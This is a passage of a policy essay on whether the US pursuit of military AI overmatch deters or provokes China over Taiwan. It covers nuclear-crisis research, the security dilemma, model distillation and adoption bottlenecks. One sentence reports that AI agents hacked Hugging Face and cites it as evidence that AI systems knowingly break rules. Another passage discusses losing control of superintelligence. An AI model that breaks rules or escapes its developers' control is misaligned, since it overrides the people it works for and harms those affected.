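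This calculation does not require Chinese leaders to want Taiwan any less, which is much of the appeal of overmatch to people who doubt that diplomacy could change what Beijing wants.

### Restraint, clarity and time

Supporters also expect that if the United States held back, China would carry on and take the lead. The White House wrote that it cannot let any nation become "so dominant that it could threaten our interests", and in his June memorandum, Trump accused competitors of using military AI with little human oversight. If the expectation and the accusation are both right, American restraint would do little to reduce the amount of military AI in the world and would leave the less careful state ahead.

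This is a good argument against holding back alone, but it doesn't show that overmatch is necessary. The United States could also avoid giving up the lead to China by keeping level with it, or by being able to stop a landing.

Another argument is that wars can begin because two governments disagree about who would win, and that a military balance both can see makes this mistake less likely. The political scientist Sarah Kreps makes a similar argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which she means a system that can reason, learn and plan across many domains. "Racing Toward Clarity", her essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), locates the main danger in the period before AGI arrives, when states cannot tell what their rivals have and so assume the worst. Her precedent is the years from 1945 to 1962,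 when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba while deeply uncertain about each other.

Kreps would shorten this period by developing AGI quickly and transparently. Published test results, tracking of computing power, hardware audits and records of energy use would let rivals follow each other's progress without seeing the code. She also expects AGI to help leaders in a crisis, for example by forecasting how an opponent would interpret a blockade.

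Supporters of overmatch can use Kreps's argument for speed, but she pairs it with openness. She wants governments to treat AGI as "shared infrastructure" and not as a secret weapon for whoever builds it first, and she doesn't argue that one side should be far ahead. She also concedes that openness is a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that discloses its progress while its rival hides may end up worse off. A military lead can deter only an enemy who knows about it, but a military seeking overmatch has particular reason to hide its progress, since an enemy who learns how a drone swarm finds its targets can learn to fool it.

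The last argument is that a wide lead leaves time to be careful. A military with a two-year lead can spend six months testing a new weapon and still be ahead, while one with a three-month lead would fall behind. Commercial AI offers some evidence that close competition shortens testing. In the same collection, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage reports that outside testers now get between a few days and a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months. He attributes the change partly to better procedures and partly to tighter competition. He adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all state in their policies that they may relax their safeguards if others do.

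None of this shows that the leader in a technology race would use spare time for tests. Theorists have examined that question with formal models of such races. Hegseth's 30-day deadline for new models does not suggest that the Pentagon would use the time for tests.

### Evidence from nuclear crises

Most statistical tests of military superiority concern nuclear weapons, and the best-known result in its favour comes from Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*. Kroenig assembled data on 52 "crisis dyads", each pitting one nuclear-armed state against one opponent. States with a larger arsenal than their opponent were more likely to achieve their goals in the crisis. The effect was statistically significant, and it held when Kroenig controlled for conventional forces and for how states come to be in nuclear crises. He attributes the effect to resolve. In a nuclear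 crisis, each side raises the danger until one backs down, and the side that would suffer less in a nuclear war is willing to take more risk.

The same journal published a contrary finding alongside it. *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013) examined more than 200 military threats from 1918 to 2001 that aimed to make another state change its behaviour, which political scientists call compellence. Threats from nuclear states succeeded no more often than other threats. Sechser and Fuhrmann think this is because nuclear weapons are of little use for seizing territory, and using them as a punishment would do too much harm to the state that used them. They allow that the weapons may still help with deterrence, which aims to stop a state from acting in the first place.

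The three scholars criticised one another's work that year on the blog Duck of Minerva, where Kroenig defended his theory. They disagree partly because they asked different questions. Kroenig compared larger arsenals with smaller ones, while Sechser and Fuhrmann's main result compares states that have nuclear weapons with states that do not, so both findings could be true.

A more serious problem is that Kroenig's result may not survive small changes in method. *Survivability Not Superiority*, a reanalysis of his data, calls the finding "extremely unrobust". It disappeared under other reasonable codings of the cases and other statistical models, and the reanalysis pointed to a secure second-strike capability instead. The data contain only 52 observations, many from the same crises, so recoding a few can change the result. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) argues that findings across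 this research conflict because nuclear crises do not all work in the same way, so a study's result depends on which crises it includes.

Winning crises is also a poor measure of whether superiority keeps the peace. If it does, rivals should start fewer crises with stronger states. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* (Suh, 2023) found that a superior arsenal did not make a nuclear-armed opponent less likely to start one. *Nuclear balance and extended deterrence*, also by Suh, found that during the Cold War, a superpower's nuclear advantage over the other did not significantly reduce the chance that its allies would become targets of military disputes. The second result is more relevant to Taiwan, which relies on a stronger partner for protection.

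Even in theory, nuclear superiority clearly improves a state's security only in limited circumstances. Debs (2026), in *On Nuclear Superiority and National Security*, reaches this result with a model that assumes the nuclear balance matters militarily, which favours superiority. In the model, when greater capabilities make striking first more attractive, they may win a state better terms in peacetime, but only by raising the risk of disaster.

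### From warheads to drones

The nuclear findings probably understate how much a conventional lead can influence a rival. A state with a few hundred surviving warheads can ruin one with thousands, so extra warheads may change few decisions. Better drones and faster targeting could decide who wins a battle over a landing beach, so a rival's leaders would probably give them more weight than extra warheads.

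Evidence from conventional deterrence supports the view more strongly. *What Deters and Why* (Mazarr, Chan and colleagues, 2018), a RAND study for the US Army, examined 39 American efforts since 1945 to deter attacks on other countries. Of these, 24 had succeeded, 11 had failed and four were still under way. The United States and its allies did not have a clear advantage in local forces in any of the failures, and the local balance was ambiguous in eight of them.

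The pattern strongly supports the case for overmatch, but 35 cases cannot establish its cause. The United States may have had clear local advantages mostly in places that nobody badly wanted to attack. Deterrence also never failed where Washington was clear about what it wanted and what it would do, and it sometimes succeeded where the adversary had stronger local forces. A clear advantage at the point of attack is also less than overmatch, so much of the benefit might be available without overmatch.

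Nuclear weapons still limit what a conventional lead can achieve. In his essay in the AGI collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a state with massive AI-driven advantages in conventional forces could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. This limit matters less for the defence of Taiwan, where the United States would not be the invader. But a Chinese government that lost the battle at sea would still have its nuclear weapons, and American planners would have to consider how it might use them.

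A lead in AI is also harder to assess than a lead in warheads, though both are difficult. *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It* criticises the statistical studies for assuming that warhead counts measure capability and that governments know the true balance. Even developers have trouble establishing what an AI model can do. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), notes that a model may fail at a task with little computing time and succeed with more. Many of the national security experts interviewed for the paper thought that adoption would matter most. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, compared a military that cannot absorb AI to a man at a feast with his jaw wired shut.

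A Chinese analyst could therefore know every published score of an American model without knowing how well American units fight with it. In the Taiwan example, suppose the true chance of a successful invasion is 0.2 but Beijing believes it is 0.6. China then attacks, and although the United States will probably win, its lead has failed to prevent the war.

### What Taiwan requires

Taiwan's history gives the view some support. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank, holds that the threat of a conventional response deterred China in the 1950s, when American superiority was clear and Beijing believed that the United States might well intervene. An article in War on the Rocks argues that past crises over Taiwan's status ended without an invasion only because deterrence was strong, and that its weakening has made war more likely. However, American superiority did not stop China from starting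 crises by shelling islands held by Taiwan's government in 1954 and 1958. Military superiority was also not the only deterrent, because a treaty obliged the United States to help defend Taiwan from 1955 to 1980.

That commitment matters because a military lead deters only if the country that holds it seems willing to use it. Suppose an invasion has a 20 per cent chance of success if the Americans fight and a 90 per cent chance if they stay out. If *q* is the chance that they fight, China's overall chance of success is 0.9 − 0.7*q*. If we assume for simplicity that China's costs stay the same, this falls below one half only when *q* is above 4/7, or about 57 per cent.

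If Beijing values Taiwan at 200 instead of 100, attacking is worth 240*p* − 70, so a 29 per cent chance of success is enough to justify it. Overmatch still deters, but only if Beijing now puts *q*, the chance that the Americans will fight, at about 87 per cent or more. American statements may not inspire that much confidence. DW, the German broadcaster, summed up Taiwan's importance in the 2025 strategy as "essentially a floating semiconductor factory" in a useful location, whereas Beijing regards the island as part of its country. Brookings (2022) disputes that the American interests at stake are vital, though it supports deterring an attack. Better drones would do little to close this gap in motivation, except by reducing what the United States would lose by fighting.

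The view also assumes that a state can gain the lead without provoking a preventive war, and that the lead will last, which sceptics doubt because rivals copy and adapt. It assumes, too, that the rival finds not attacking acceptable. In the example, waiting was worth 0, but if Chinese leaders came to believe they were about to lose Taiwan permanently, it might be worth −60. Attacking, which is worth −42 with a 20 per cent chance of success, would then be the better choice despite those odds.

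Mazarr and colleagues found that this kind of desperation causes aggression more often than opportunism does, and nine of the 11 deterrence failures they studied involved a highly motivated aggressor. Egypt attacked Israel in 1973 without expecting to win, because the attack itself served its purpose. Mazarr and colleagues recommend being "firm but flexible", combining clear threats with reassurance so that an adversary has a way out. The White House's strategy contains some of that reassurance. Right after the sentence on military overmatch, it repeats that Washington does not support either side changing Taiwan's status on its own. That assurance may make waiting bearable for a government in Beijing that fears Taiwanese independence, and so do as much to prevent an attack as American weapons that make one look hopeless.

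## The case that seeking superiority provokes rivals

Critics of overmatch doubt that a government can reassure a rival about Taiwan while announcing that it means to dominate. Their argument applies Jervis's security dilemma to military AI. Chinese planners cannot measure an American lead or tell what it is for, so they prepare for the worst and build more than they would otherwise want. American planners cannot see inside the Chinese programme either, and they take the build-up as proof that they were right to seek a lead.

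Even if China is not peaceful, the argument holds as long as a significant part of what China builds is a response to what the United States builds.

### Why AI capability is hard to see

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors checked compliance with the treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. The treaty prohibited the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by detecting neutrons from their warheads. Nobody has a comparable instrument for a trained AI model. Some researchers try to work out what a neural network is computing, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods do not yet give evidence that all experts would accept.

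Counting hardware reveals little about how autonomous a rival's weapons are. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) examines the V-Bat, an American drone that can fly in autonomous swarms. Its onboard computer performs about 100 trillion operations a second, while the American export controls of 2023 applied to chips that perform 4,800 trillion or more. Civilian robots use the same class of chip as the V-Bat. An inspector who found one in a drone would not know whether the drone could choose a target or only hold its course.

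Simmons-Edler and colleagues found that governments and manufacturers are vague when they describe how autonomous their weapons are. The phrase "human in the loop" once suggested a person steering the weapon by remote control, but it can now also cover a person who presses a button with little idea why the software picked the target.

Even a rival who knew exactly what a model could do might not know whether to call it defensive. This is clearest in cyber operations, where finding a flaw takes the same skill whether the aim is to repair it or exploit it. In 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest for programs that find flaws in software, repair them and exploit them in opponents' systems. The winner, Mayhem, earned its makers a defence contract. Jeppe Jacobsen and Tobias Liebetrau, who describe the contest in a chapter of *Artificial Intelligence and International Conflict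 in Cyberspace*, edited by Cristiano, Broeders and colleagues (2023), add that the same company has developed ways to undermine other people's AI systems.

Specialists disagree on whether AI helps cyber attackers or defenders more. CSET's *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) collected nine arguments from the literature that AI favors attackers and nine that it favors defenders. Jacobsen and Liebetrau expect attackers to gain more. *Deception and Detection*, in the journal International Security, argues the reverse, because attackers need creative deception, which AI models do badly, while defenders need pattern recognition, which they do well. The claim that AI models are bad at the deception attackers need looks weaker since OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum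 and Dung, 2026) cites that incident as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules.

The war in Ukraine offers some evidence that defenders have the advantage on land. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) notes that cheap drones have inflicted ruinous losses on massed attacks by armoured vehicles. If that pattern lasts, a rival has less to fear from an American lead, and the argument that seeking superiority provokes rivals is somewhat weaker. But Chinese planners have to buy weapons before they know whether the pattern will last.

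The last difficulty is speed. A rival can watch an aircraft carrier being built for years, but a software update could enable a drone fleet to recognise camouflaged launchers overnight, with no change visible to satellites. Hegseth's order to have vendors' newest models ready within 30 days would make such changes routine. Frequent updates also make inspection less useful, because the inspectors' report would describe software that the military has since replaced. Fujimoto and Benz observe that nuclear weapons evolved over decades, whereas AI can change while diplomats are still negotiating.

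### How doubt turns into weapons

Uncertainty alone can enlarge an arsenal. Suppose China wants 40 mobile missile launchers to survive an American attack. If its planners are fairly sure that American forces could find and destroy between 20 and 40 per cent of its launchers, they can plan to lose 40 per cent and build 67.

Now suppose AI-guided searching has made the estimate much less certain, so that losses could be anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent. A planner preparing for the worst case would need 200 launchers to have the 40 survivors China wants. If losses were actually 30 per cent, 140 would survive, three and a half times that number. An American analyst would see the 200 launchers but not the reasoning behind them, and might well conclude that China was preparing to attack.

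American software need not have improved at all for this to happen. The true figure could have been 30 per cent all along.

Declared aims affect which part of the range a planner uses. A planner in Beijing who believed that the United States had no interest in hunting these launchers might settle for the middle of the range, 50 per cent, and ask for 80. That choice is hard to defend after Hegseth has called for "Military AI Dominance" and Trump has promised an advantage over "any and all adversaries". Before such statements, doubt about American intentions could support an argument for a smaller force as well as a larger one.

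The numbers are invented, and real planners have limited budgets and cheaper options, such as decoys. Still, worst-case planning is official Chinese policy. The government's November 2025 arms control white paper describes its approach to military AI as staying prepared for "worst-case scenarios and potential threats".

### China's official argument

Chinese diplomats made a version of this case before the current American strategy existed. The *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) called on countries, especially major powers, to "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage" through AI. It linked seeking such an advantage to miscalculation, lost trust and escalation. It also warned against using AI to start wars or pursue hegemony, and against the "premature use" of technologies that could have serious consequences.

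*China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from China's State Council Information Office, says that "a certain country" seeks "absolute strategic superiority" by expanding its armaments, raising its combat readiness and provoking confrontation between blocs. It blames this for a worsening arms race and for regional conflicts. The unnamed country is almost certainly the United States, which is how Michael Clarke (2025) of the Australia-China Relations Institute in Sydney reads it.

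AI is only a small part of this complaint, which mostly concerns alliances, nuclear policy and American missiles stationed in Asia. Military AI and missile defence appear in a list of technologies that are changing the relation between offence and defence. The white paper came out six weeks before Hegseth's AI strategy, so it cannot be a reaction to that strategy, although overmatch had been national policy since 2017.

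Both texts come from a government that would gain if the United States held back. A state without an "absolute" advantage gives up nothing by accepting a rule against one. The position paper also allows "advanced weapon systems" that serve "legitimate defense", so China could catch up without breaking the rule it proposed.

China's own conduct is not very consistent with the complaint. The State Council Information Office declared in the white paper that China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race", but said in the same sentence that it is advancing "military intelligence", which here appears to mean the spread of AI through its forces. The AI contracts and the parade described earlier are part of that effort. Officials also claimed "the utmost restraint" on nuclear weapons while listing improvements in early warning, rapid response and the ability to get past missile defences.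 Clarke suspects that Beijing may consider arms control with Washington only once it has reached at least parity.

Officials also wrote in the white paper that, at present, openness about "intentions and policies" has the most practical significance. In other words, they want other governments to rely on what China says about its nuclear forces and not ask for numbers. An American planner with only those statements to go on will assume the worst about China, for the same reasons critics of overmatch give for Chinese fears.

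This makes China an unreliable source, but its complaint may still be true. A government can want to catch up with a rival and also fear it.

### Whose race is it?

Jacobsen and Liebetrau think the idea of an AI arms race has deeper roots than the careless language that some scholars blame and hope politicians and journalists will drop. They trace the race to a belief that has dominated American military thinking since the 1970s, that technological superiority produces military superiority. The quick victory over Iraq in 1991 seemed to confirm it. In 2016 Robert Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, presented a new strategy that relied on AI and autonomy because the United States could not match Russia and China "tank for tank". Within this way of thinking, falling behind in technology threatens the nation's existence.

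If they are right, softer speeches would not reassure China, because the programmes would continue. They also point out that each system the Pentagon connects to its network gives an attacker another way in, so a rival can attack the network instead of matching it. Chinese writers on "systems confrontation" recommend something similar. But the chapter's evidence is about American thinking. It shows why the United States would keep seeking a lead, but doesn't establish how much of China's programme is a response.

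Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher whom Rendall and colleagues quote, says the idea that China is racing towards superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". MINT Research's *AI in War and by the Military* summarises the danger as a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which Americans use the supposed race to justify cutting corners on safety and adopting military AI faster.

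Rendall and colleagues apply the security dilemma to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and see three dangers in racing for it. The first is that the United States might lose. The second is that the race might cause a war, since each side could misjudge a balance of power that "escapes easy counting", or enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems. The third is that the winner might lose control of the system it built, because racing leaves less time and money for safety. They do not think China is clearly racing for superintelligence now, but they warn that it may feel compelled to if the American story takes hold.

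Rendall and colleagues also answer the argument that a wide lead gives a country time for caution. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed in 2024 that the United States build "a healthy lead" and use part of it to work on safety. They reply that this assumes China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first, and that an American government with a lead would choose to use it for safety. They find little sign that the Trump administration would.

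The argument against racing for superintelligence applies only partly to drones and targeting software. A country can decline to join that race and still buy military AI as fast as it can. China's tenders suggest that it is at least buying a lot of military AI.

AI researchers have added the concern that autonomous weapons could make a rival more willing to fight. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that these weapons make war politically easier because fewer of the attacker's soldiers die. With fewer deaths to justify to voters, a government may start more small conflicts, and a small conflict between major powers can grow. On this view, technical progress makes the problem worse, and a more accurate weapon may cause more wars even if it kills fewer civilians in each one. Fujimoto and Benz build on this work and conclude that arms control in its present form is unprepared for military AI.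 Both papers are position papers, which argue for a view without testing it, and neither measures whether one country's autonomous weapons made another build more.

### How strong the provocation has to be

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) present the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma and then argue against it. Each side scores 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Racing therefore always scores higher if the rival's decision does not depend on yours, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that racing makes the rival more likely to race.

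The better choice depends on how much more likely the rival is to hold back if you do. Suppose the rival holds back 80 per cent of the time if you hold back, but only 10 per cent of the time if you race. Restraint is then worth 0.8 × 3, or 2.4, and racing is worth 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2, or 2.2, so restraint is slightly better. If the 80 per cent falls to 70, restraint is worth 2.1 and racing is better again.

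Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum caution that only the order of the payoffs is meaningful, so the percentages cannot settle which policy is best. They do illustrate how much advocates of restraint can have to prove. With these payoffs, the case for restraint holds only if American restraint makes Chinese restraint likely. Showing that American racing annoys China or speeds it up a little is not enough.

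Many supporters of overmatch think American restraint would not lead China to hold back. If Chinese leaders want Taiwan for its own sake, they will treat that restraint as an opportunity. Critics can reply that the United States could keep enough force to stop a landing while giving up the talk of dominance and the systems that seem to threaten China's nuclear deterrent. This reply is good for ships and missiles but weaker for AI, because Beijing could not easily check whether targeting software was being used to find landing craft or missile launchers.

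Another objection is that China would build these weapons whatever the United States did. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* raises the possibility that today's competition is "parallel modernization", with each country buying similar equipment for its own reasons. Ukraine's Avengers system scans drone video and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week. Any general staff could decide to buy something similar because of those results, regardless of American strategy.

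The same paper cites the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who argued in 2021 that military AI spending was growing too slowly to count as an arms race. This year the Pentagon requested a huge increase in funding for autonomous warfare, which has weakened his argument, although Congress has supported only a small part of the increase.

American policy may affect how many drones China buys, how quickly, and for what purpose, so critics need not claim that China would otherwise have bought none. A China that felt safer might still modernise its army but spend less on extra launchers or on weapons for blinding American satellites.

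Chinese complaints are probably propaganda, in the sense that officials publish them for effect. They can still be sincere, but public statements are easy to make, so they are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders fear. Decisions that require China to spend money or take risks are better evidence.

### Telling provocation from parallel ambition

The two explanations lead to different expectations about how China's programme should develop.

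| Evidence | If American policy provoked the build-up | If China would have built anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Changes follow American decisions | Changes follow Chinese plans, new technology or foreign wars |
| Choice of weapons | Many aim at particular American systems | Most are what any large military would buy |
| Internal arguments | Officials cite American programmes when they ask for money | Officials cite Taiwan, prestige or efficiency |
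| After an American cutback | The programme slows or changes direction | The programme continues |

No single row is decisive. China might build jammers aimed at American data links because it fears attack, or because it plans to invade Taiwan and expects the Americans to intervene. Timing can also mislead, since both countries may be reacting to the same advance in commercial AI. Officials' internal arguments would be the most direct evidence, but they are mostly secret, and officials in any country exaggerate threats when seeking funding.

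A change in American policy that had nothing to do with China would best test whether seeking superiority provokes rivals. Congress may be providing one by withholding most of the money for autonomous weapons in a domestic budget dispute. If Chinese purchases slow over the next few years, that will support the provocation argument, while continued growth at the same rate will count against it. The result would still be hard to interpret, because Chinese planners may have responded to what the Pentagon announced in April rather than to what Congress later funded.

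## The case that AI gives no lasting military superiority

Some writers doubt that a country could get far ahead in military AI and stay there, although supporters and critics of overmatch usually assume one could. These writers argue that AI spreads too quickly for anyone to keep a large lead, and that armies gain from it mainly by changing how they work.

### Is there an arms race?

Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, used the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race, in which comparable rivals increase their military spending abnormally fast because they are competing with each other. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 per cent. Military AI spending looked tiny by comparison. One estimate put AI research at about $5 billion, or 0.7 per cent, of the Pentagon's 2020 budget.

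The 2027 request includes $58.5 billion for AI, which is about 4 per cent of the total and nearly 12 times the 2020 estimate. Taken at face value, the two figures imply growth of about 42 per cent a year, but the 2020 estimate counted only research and development, while most of the new money is for computing infrastructure. In the *Department of War* chapter of the 2027 budget, the White House asked for a 44 per cent rise in military spending as a whole.

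Congress is unlikely to grant it. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $1.07 trillion. By the White House's figures, the military received about $1 trillion in 2026, including one-off money, so the total would rise by less than 10 per cent even before adjusting for inflation. Wallace's definition also requires the rival's military spending growth to be accelerating, but the increases Beijing announced from 2022 to 2025 were steady, at about 7 per cent a year.

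Much of the American request also has little to do with AI. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) allocates $102.5 billion to "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy" and $113.1 billion to the defence industrial base, including critical minerals.

Scharre's denial of an AI arms race therefore still holds on Wallace's definition, though less clearly than in 2021. The narrower claim that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race fits 2026 better. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, found that scholars tend to agree with this claim because AI has so many civilian uses, though they allow that the competition could include a race in military applications.

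Scharre warned that belief in a race could lead militaries to cut corners on testing. He also described a danger that exists even without unusual spending. If each side automates more to keep up with the other, both lose control and neither gains an advantage. In 2016 the Pentagon's Robert Work asked how the United States should respond if its competitors' machines made decisions faster, "even if they're bad". Scharre compared the problem to automated share trading, which has contributed to sudden crashes. Regulators responded by halting trading when prices move too fast, but there is no regulator with the power to halt a war in the same way.

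### Why others can catch up

By 2026 Scharre had become more pessimistic about American technology, writing in *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) that the United States and China had reached "essentially technological parity" in AI, with Chinese models a few months behind. Companies develop the best models for a commercial market, so armies everywhere can soon get something similar. Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with enough chips can run and adapt those models. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best of these open models were about three months behind the leaders.

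A developer can also use a technique called distillation to copy a model whose weights are secret. The developer sends the stronger "teacher" model many questions and trains its own "student" model to answer in the same way. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, cites a 2023 Stanford experiment that cost about $600, in which researchers used an OpenAI model's answers to teach a small Meta model to follow instructions. That price excludes the $82,000 that, by Elbaum's figures, Meta had spent training the small model. Distillation makes the last part of catching up cheap, but the student has to be fairly capable already.

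In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Elbaum says distillation is a major reason the gap between the two countries' models is narrowing. On the Arena leaderboard, where people vote for the better of two answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 17 per cent in 2023 to 2.7 per cent. These votes may not reflect differences in harder work, such as planning an air campaign.

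Distillation trains one model on another's answers, so a company can slow it by holding its model back. Anthropic and OpenAI both held back models in 2026 because they feared the models would help cyberattackers. Scharre hopes such restrictions, together with action against distillation, could stretch a three-month lead to 18 months, but he does not expect more than that.

Weapons have often proved harder to copy than this suggests. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli (2019) compared Germany's effort to match the British navy before the First World War with China's effort to match American stealth fighters. Germany soon built comparable battleships, but China struggled to reproduce the American aircraft's performance even with the help of cyber espionage. Gilli and Gilli attribute the difference to the enormous growth in the complexity of weapons. Much of the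 knowledge needed to build a stealth fighter lies in the experience of engineers and firms, so stealing the drawings does not provide it.

A stolen AI model, by contrast, works as soon as someone loads it onto suitable chips. A battle management system is more like the fighter, because engineers have to connect it to radars, satellites and missile units, clean up the data and train the staff who will use it. The Pentagon has been developing its Maven system since 2017. The difficulty of copying that Gilli and Gilli describe therefore does little to protect a lead in models, but it may do a good deal to protect a lead in the systems that armies build around them.

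The United States has to catch up in cheap drones. Scharre reports that Ukraine makes four million a year while the US Army is acquiring 50,000. Chinese companies dominate the commercial market that supplied much of the technology in small military drones.

### The gap in computing power

China can copy a model without being able to run it on the same scale. Scharre compares computing power today with manufacturing capacity in the industrial age. If two militaries have the same model, the one with more chips can run more copies of it, each for longer.

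Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. At that ratio, the American site could run about 14 copies of a model for every one at Horinger. The comparison covers only one site in each country, and a military does not need a whole data centre to plan a landing. Even so, computing power is probably the most durable American advantage in AI, and it is a good reason to doubt that the two countries are evenly matched.

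AI's value in war depends on whether a military is short of analysis. The American and Israeli war against Iran in early 2026 suggests that the United States was not. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026) cites an American intelligence official who said that image recognition had raised the number of targets the military could process from under 100 a day to 1,000. Adding Anthropic's Claude to Maven raised it to 5,000. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. If the figures are comparable, the military could process targets nearly 15 times as fast as it hit them.

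Iran still launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones, and in June Scharre wrote that its government remained in place and controlled the Strait of Hormuz. A war with China would be very different, and faster targeting might matter more against a landing fleet that has to be stopped within days. But the Iran war is the best recent test of large-scale AI-assisted targeting, and the United States had not achieved its objectives there.

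### Prediction and judgment

In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay explain why faster analysis may help less than expected. They treat machine learning as a way to make prediction easier, where prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a shape in a photograph is a missile launcher. Easier prediction makes the things people use with it more valuable, namely good data and judgment. Judgment here means deciding what matters and how much.

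The object on the coastal road may be a launcher or a fuel truck. Suppose a commander values destroying a launcher at 10 and counts hitting a civilian truck as a loss of 40. If *p* is the probability that the object is a launcher, an attack is worth 10*p* − 40(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is above 0.8. A second commander, who counts the same mistake as a loss of 90, needs *p* to be above 0.9. If the software reports 85 per cent, the first commander fires and the second waits. A better model would improve the estimate of *p*, but it would not settle whether the loss should be 40 or 90.

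Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI to make military organisations more complex, because they will need more people to manage data and decide what the machines are for. They also expect enemies to attack the data and human judgment that AI depends on. Steckler gives examples of attacks on data. Chinese troops are reportedly training to corrupt an enemy's data, and American Marines once got past an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees.

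The argument is weaker in one respect than it was in 2022. Most military AI then labelled images or forecast breakdowns, whereas current models can carry out long tasks that involve many small choices, and so can do some of what Goldfarb and Lindsay called judgment. But a government still has to decide which risks to civilians it will accept, and poor data can cause errors in an agent as easily as in a classifier.

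### Eight bottlenecks

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, studied what stops the American military from using AI more widely, using autonomous drones as a case study. He sorted the obstacles into eight groups, drawing on his own service and on interviews with officials, engineers and members of Ukraine's armed forces.

| Bottleneck | Example |
|---|---|
| Technical problems | Recognition models that fit on small onboard computers do about 30 per cent worse than laboratory versions |
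| Cultural inertia | The Army paired Apache helicopters with unsuitable Shadow drones until 2025 |
| Bureaucracy | Under Replicator, one office managed the Switchblade's airframe and another its munition |
| Politics | Congress has repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring its Global Hawk drones |
| Industry | American drone makers depend on China for batteries and rare earth minerals |
| Testing | The Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, first flew in 2013 but was not ready for operations until 2019 |
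| Integration | During the 2024 fighting with the Houthis, a warship captain put off an AI update because of doubts about using it in combat |
| Human oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan in the late 2010s sometimes waited an hour for permission to fire |

The Shadow drone is the most instructive failure because the technology already existed. Infantry units had valued it for reconnaissance. The Army then gave it to helicopter squadrons, where it took too long to launch and could not fly in weather that Apaches could handle. Some units left their Shadows behind when they deployed. But the Army kept the programme going, and in 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its best aviation battalion, partly for the squadron's commitment to the programme.

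Steckler concludes that AI use is growing but has not changed how the United States fights. A war for survival would remove many of the obstacles to adoption, but not the shortage of factories or the difficulty of retraining a large force, and by then it might be too late to start. He would keep testing and human oversight, even though they slow adoption, because soldiers will not rely on a weapon they do not trust.

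The study doesn't establish how much each bottleneck matters, and it doesn't compare the United States with China. That comparison matters because slow American adoption erodes an American lead only if China adopts faster. Chinese military writers have described their own problems with data and trust.

A military can lose a lead in AI models by adopting them slowly. Suppose American companies are six months ahead, and the Chinese military gets an equivalent model six months after the American military does. If both militaries take 24 months to turn a model into a working system, the Americans have theirs six months earlier. If the Americans take 36 months and the Chinese still take 24, China finishes first, 30 months after the American military got its model. Hegseth's 30-day rule speeds up only the delivery of the model, which is the shortest part of the process.

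The same arithmetic counts against the claim that no lead can last. If the Americans took 12 months and the Chinese 36, the American lead in the field would be 30 months, far longer than any lead in models. Britain pioneered the aircraft carrier, but by the Second World War it had fallen behind Japan and the United States, partly because it had put the air force in charge of naval aviation. Good organisation is hard to steal, so a military that learned to use AI well could keep its advantage for years, even if its rivals had the same models.

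### What short leads do to the case for overmatch

A lead that lasts only months would deter much less than supporters of overmatch hope, because a Chinese government that expected to lose a war this year could wait until next year. So short a lead also would not leave the spare time for testing that supporters promise.

Even if AI gives the United States no lasting military superiority, China's fears might not shrink, because its planners cannot measure the American lead and are buying missile launchers that will serve for decades. On this view, pursuing overmatch could cause most of the provocation its critics describe while providing little of the safety its supporters promise.

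Supporters of overmatch can argue that deterrence also depends on perception, so China may be too cautious to attack if it overrates American AI. This may well be true for a while, but the same overestimate would give China a reason to build more weapons, and its caution would end once Chinese leaders thought they had caught up.

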